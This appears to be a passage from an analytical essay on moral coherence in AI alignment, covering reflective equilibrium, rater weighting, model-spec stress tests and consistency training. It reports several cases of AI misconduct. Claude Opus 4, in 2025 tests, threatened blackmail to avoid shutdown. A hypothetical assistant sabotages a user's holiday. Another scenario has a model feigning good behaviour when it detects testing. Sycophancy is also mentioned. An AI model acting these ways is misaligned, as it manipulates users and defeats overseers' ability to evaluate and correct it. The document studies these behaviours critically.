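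A separate objection is that reflection may have several stable endpoints. Two careful people can reach conflicting equilibria, and one person can reach different ones depending on where they start and how they reflect. Scanlon replies that two people who disagree should trace where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice. If neither made a mistake, both views may be justified, which he regards as pluralism, not relativism. Rawls accepted that even one person might not have a unique equilibrium.

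These replies defend the method but weaken the case for forced agreement. If two equilibria are equally justified, a developer has no moral reason to train a model towards only one of them. If a company did so anyway, a random seed could determine which moral outlook all of its millions of users encounter.

Even a single user may not have one set of values to discover. The essay *The self-unalignment problem* describes a user who asks an assistant to choose a holiday for them and their partner. The assistant works out that, after long reflection, the user would want to end the relationship, so it books a horrible place to bring on a breakup. The essay also warns that when a system reflects on someone's behalf, values that are easier to compute could gain an unfair advantage.

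### Brophy's case for reflective equilibrium

Brophy argues that wide reflective equilibrium both describes how developers align models and shows how they could do it better. He compares pretraining text to unexamined moral reactions, and filtered demonstrations and ratings to considered judgments. Developers then adjust the model in light of principles, ethical theories, law and evidence about its effects. Tests that only measure whether a model's answers match human opinion cannot show that its values are justified, so he thinks developers should also evaluate the process that produced them.

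His main practical proposal is to let difficult cases change the principles used in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles. He describes these principles as fixed in current practice. Under his proposal, software would score how well the model's judgments fit the principles and background theories, and persistent conflicts would trigger a review of the principles under human oversight.

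Brophy acknowledges that language models are not conscious and do not hold beliefs as people do. In his account, the designers do the reflecting. That makes the analogy more plausible, but it also means a model's training on its own answers doesn't count as reflection in his sense. Another weakness of his mapping is that it lists a constitution both among the principles under examination and among the background theories meant to test them. A constitution cannot independently support itself, so the review would need evidence or arguments from elsewhere.

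He presents no experiment and calls some of his technical proposals preliminary. He also does not require one answer to every moral question. He suggests treating frameworks such as consequentialism and deontology as separate equilibria, and trying several constitutions for different cultures.

### Weighting raters and finding common ground

Developers can also deal with contradictions before they reach the model. Huang and colleagues estimate how reliable each rater is, infer a hidden "ground truth" label from the ratings, and give more weight to comparisons on which raters agree. They report that their method outperforms widely used ones on alignment benchmarks.

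Weighting raters by reliability makes sense when a question has a correct answer. In a simple version, where raters make independent errors and a rater is right with probability *r*, the best weight for that rater's yes-or-no vote is ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and two who are right 60% of the time get 0.41 each, so the more reliable rater can outvote the other two.

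On a question of values, treating agreement as accuracy can make a minority opinion look like an error. Suppose six of ten raters always take one side and four always take the other. Each majority rater agrees with 56% of the other raters, and each minority rater with 33%. A procedure that treated these rates as accuracy would give minority votes a log-odds weight of −0.69, counting them as evidence for the opposite view. Asking raters the same question more than once is a better test of carelessness, because a person can hold an unpopular opinion consistently.

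Another option is to look for a statement that both sides accept. Rawls later hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different moral outlooks support the same political principles for different reasons. Brophy points to Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used the online platform Polis to gather public input on a model's principles.

In the example of the ailing father, each side might accept some statements more readily than others. The figures below are invented.

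| Statement | Accepted by the 60% | Accepted by the 40% | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She may refuse." | 95% | 10% | 61% |
| "She has a duty to go." | 10% | 95% | 44% |
| "The family should make sure he has care, but she need not provide all of it." | 70% | 75% | 72% |

Scoring each statement by its support on the side that favours it less would select the last one. Its overall support is also above two-thirds, the threshold that rules out three-way contradictions if every accepted statement meets it. But the statement leaves open whether she may refuse to leave her job. The two sides might also accept it because they understand "make sure he has care" differently, and they would then disagree again as soon as someone applied it.

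### Training to one written standard

A written standard replaces many authors' judgments with a single document, but that document can contradict itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* tested this using values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. The researchers used language models to turn pairs of these values into requests that forced a choice between them, such as one for a one-paragraph promise, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve a company's IT costs. They then scored 12 models' answers from 0 to 6 on how strongly each answer favoured each value, and measured the spread of the scores.

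Three judge models assessed responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, and the majority verdict decided each result. One judge, o3, was also among the five models tested. The table shows results for 1,000 requests of each kind. A response was flagged if the judges considered it either a violation or ambiguous.

| Requests | No model flagged | All five models flagged |
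|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers and all of them seem to break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer, although each model could also have made a different mistake. The researchers found that the instruction to assume good intentions can conflict with the safety restrictions, for example when a request could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. They designed the requests to create conflicts, so the figures do not measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

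The three judges often disagreed about what the specification required. Each pair gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss's kappa across all three was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied an otherwise standard list of topics. One judge considered this permissible because the list contained nothing false, while another thought the omission breached factual accuracy.

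*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, annotators and training algorithms have to decide between them. The people who apply a standard can therefore reintroduce the disagreements it was supposed to settle. Clearer priorities would remove some of these disagreements. A published standard at least lets outsiders see what the developer has decided and object, which is much harder when the choice comes from a majority vote inside a training procedure.

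### Whether coherence makes a model safer

Some researchers worry that consistency training could make a model more dangerous. Pres and colleagues describe how a model trained to behave consistently across many settings and to describe its behaviour accurately might learn a stable representation of itself, because this is an efficient way to meet both requirements. The model could then recognise when people are testing it and plan over longer periods. If it had harmful aims, it could use these abilities to appear well behaved under observation.

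Pres and colleagues do not find this objection decisive. They argue that a consistent model is easier to audit, because people can compare its descriptions of itself with its behavior. Deception should be harder to sustain when the checks cover a wide range of situations, and a model trained to describe itself faithfully might even report a deceptive intention. They still recommend testing such models for deception and for awareness of being tested, since people can find a false explanation persuasive.

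Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide evidence about the kind of failure to expect. They divide a model's error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes between attempts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

*Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within one family of models, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors tended to be less coherent, but this trend was noisy.

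Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Consistency training could change that balance, because it removes variance without necessarily correcting bias. The table shows a simple case with one right answer, where a right response scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Training makes the model always give its most common response.

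| Model | Chance of being right | Bias² | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right, before training | 60% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Usually right, after training | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually wrong, before training | 40% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Usually wrong, after training | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the model's usual response is harmful, its inconsistency prevents some of the harm, and consistency training removes that protection. Africa and Mani's finding that such training can amplify sycophancy fits this pattern. But random failures can also be disastrous when a model controls something important, and they may be harder to reproduce and fix. Hägele and colleagues measured repeated attempts at the same task, so their results are weak evidence about contradictions between different questions. Their measure of bias also requires a target, and contested moral questions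 have no agreed one.

The dispute therefore depends partly on what a model becomes consistent with. In Anthropic's safety tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy reads this as incoherence between the model's principles and its behaviour under pressure. Training could close the gap by making the model keep to its principles under pressure, or by weakening the principles until they permitted blackmail. A developer who wants the safer result has to specify whether the principles or the behaviour should change, then test the model in situations the training did not cover.
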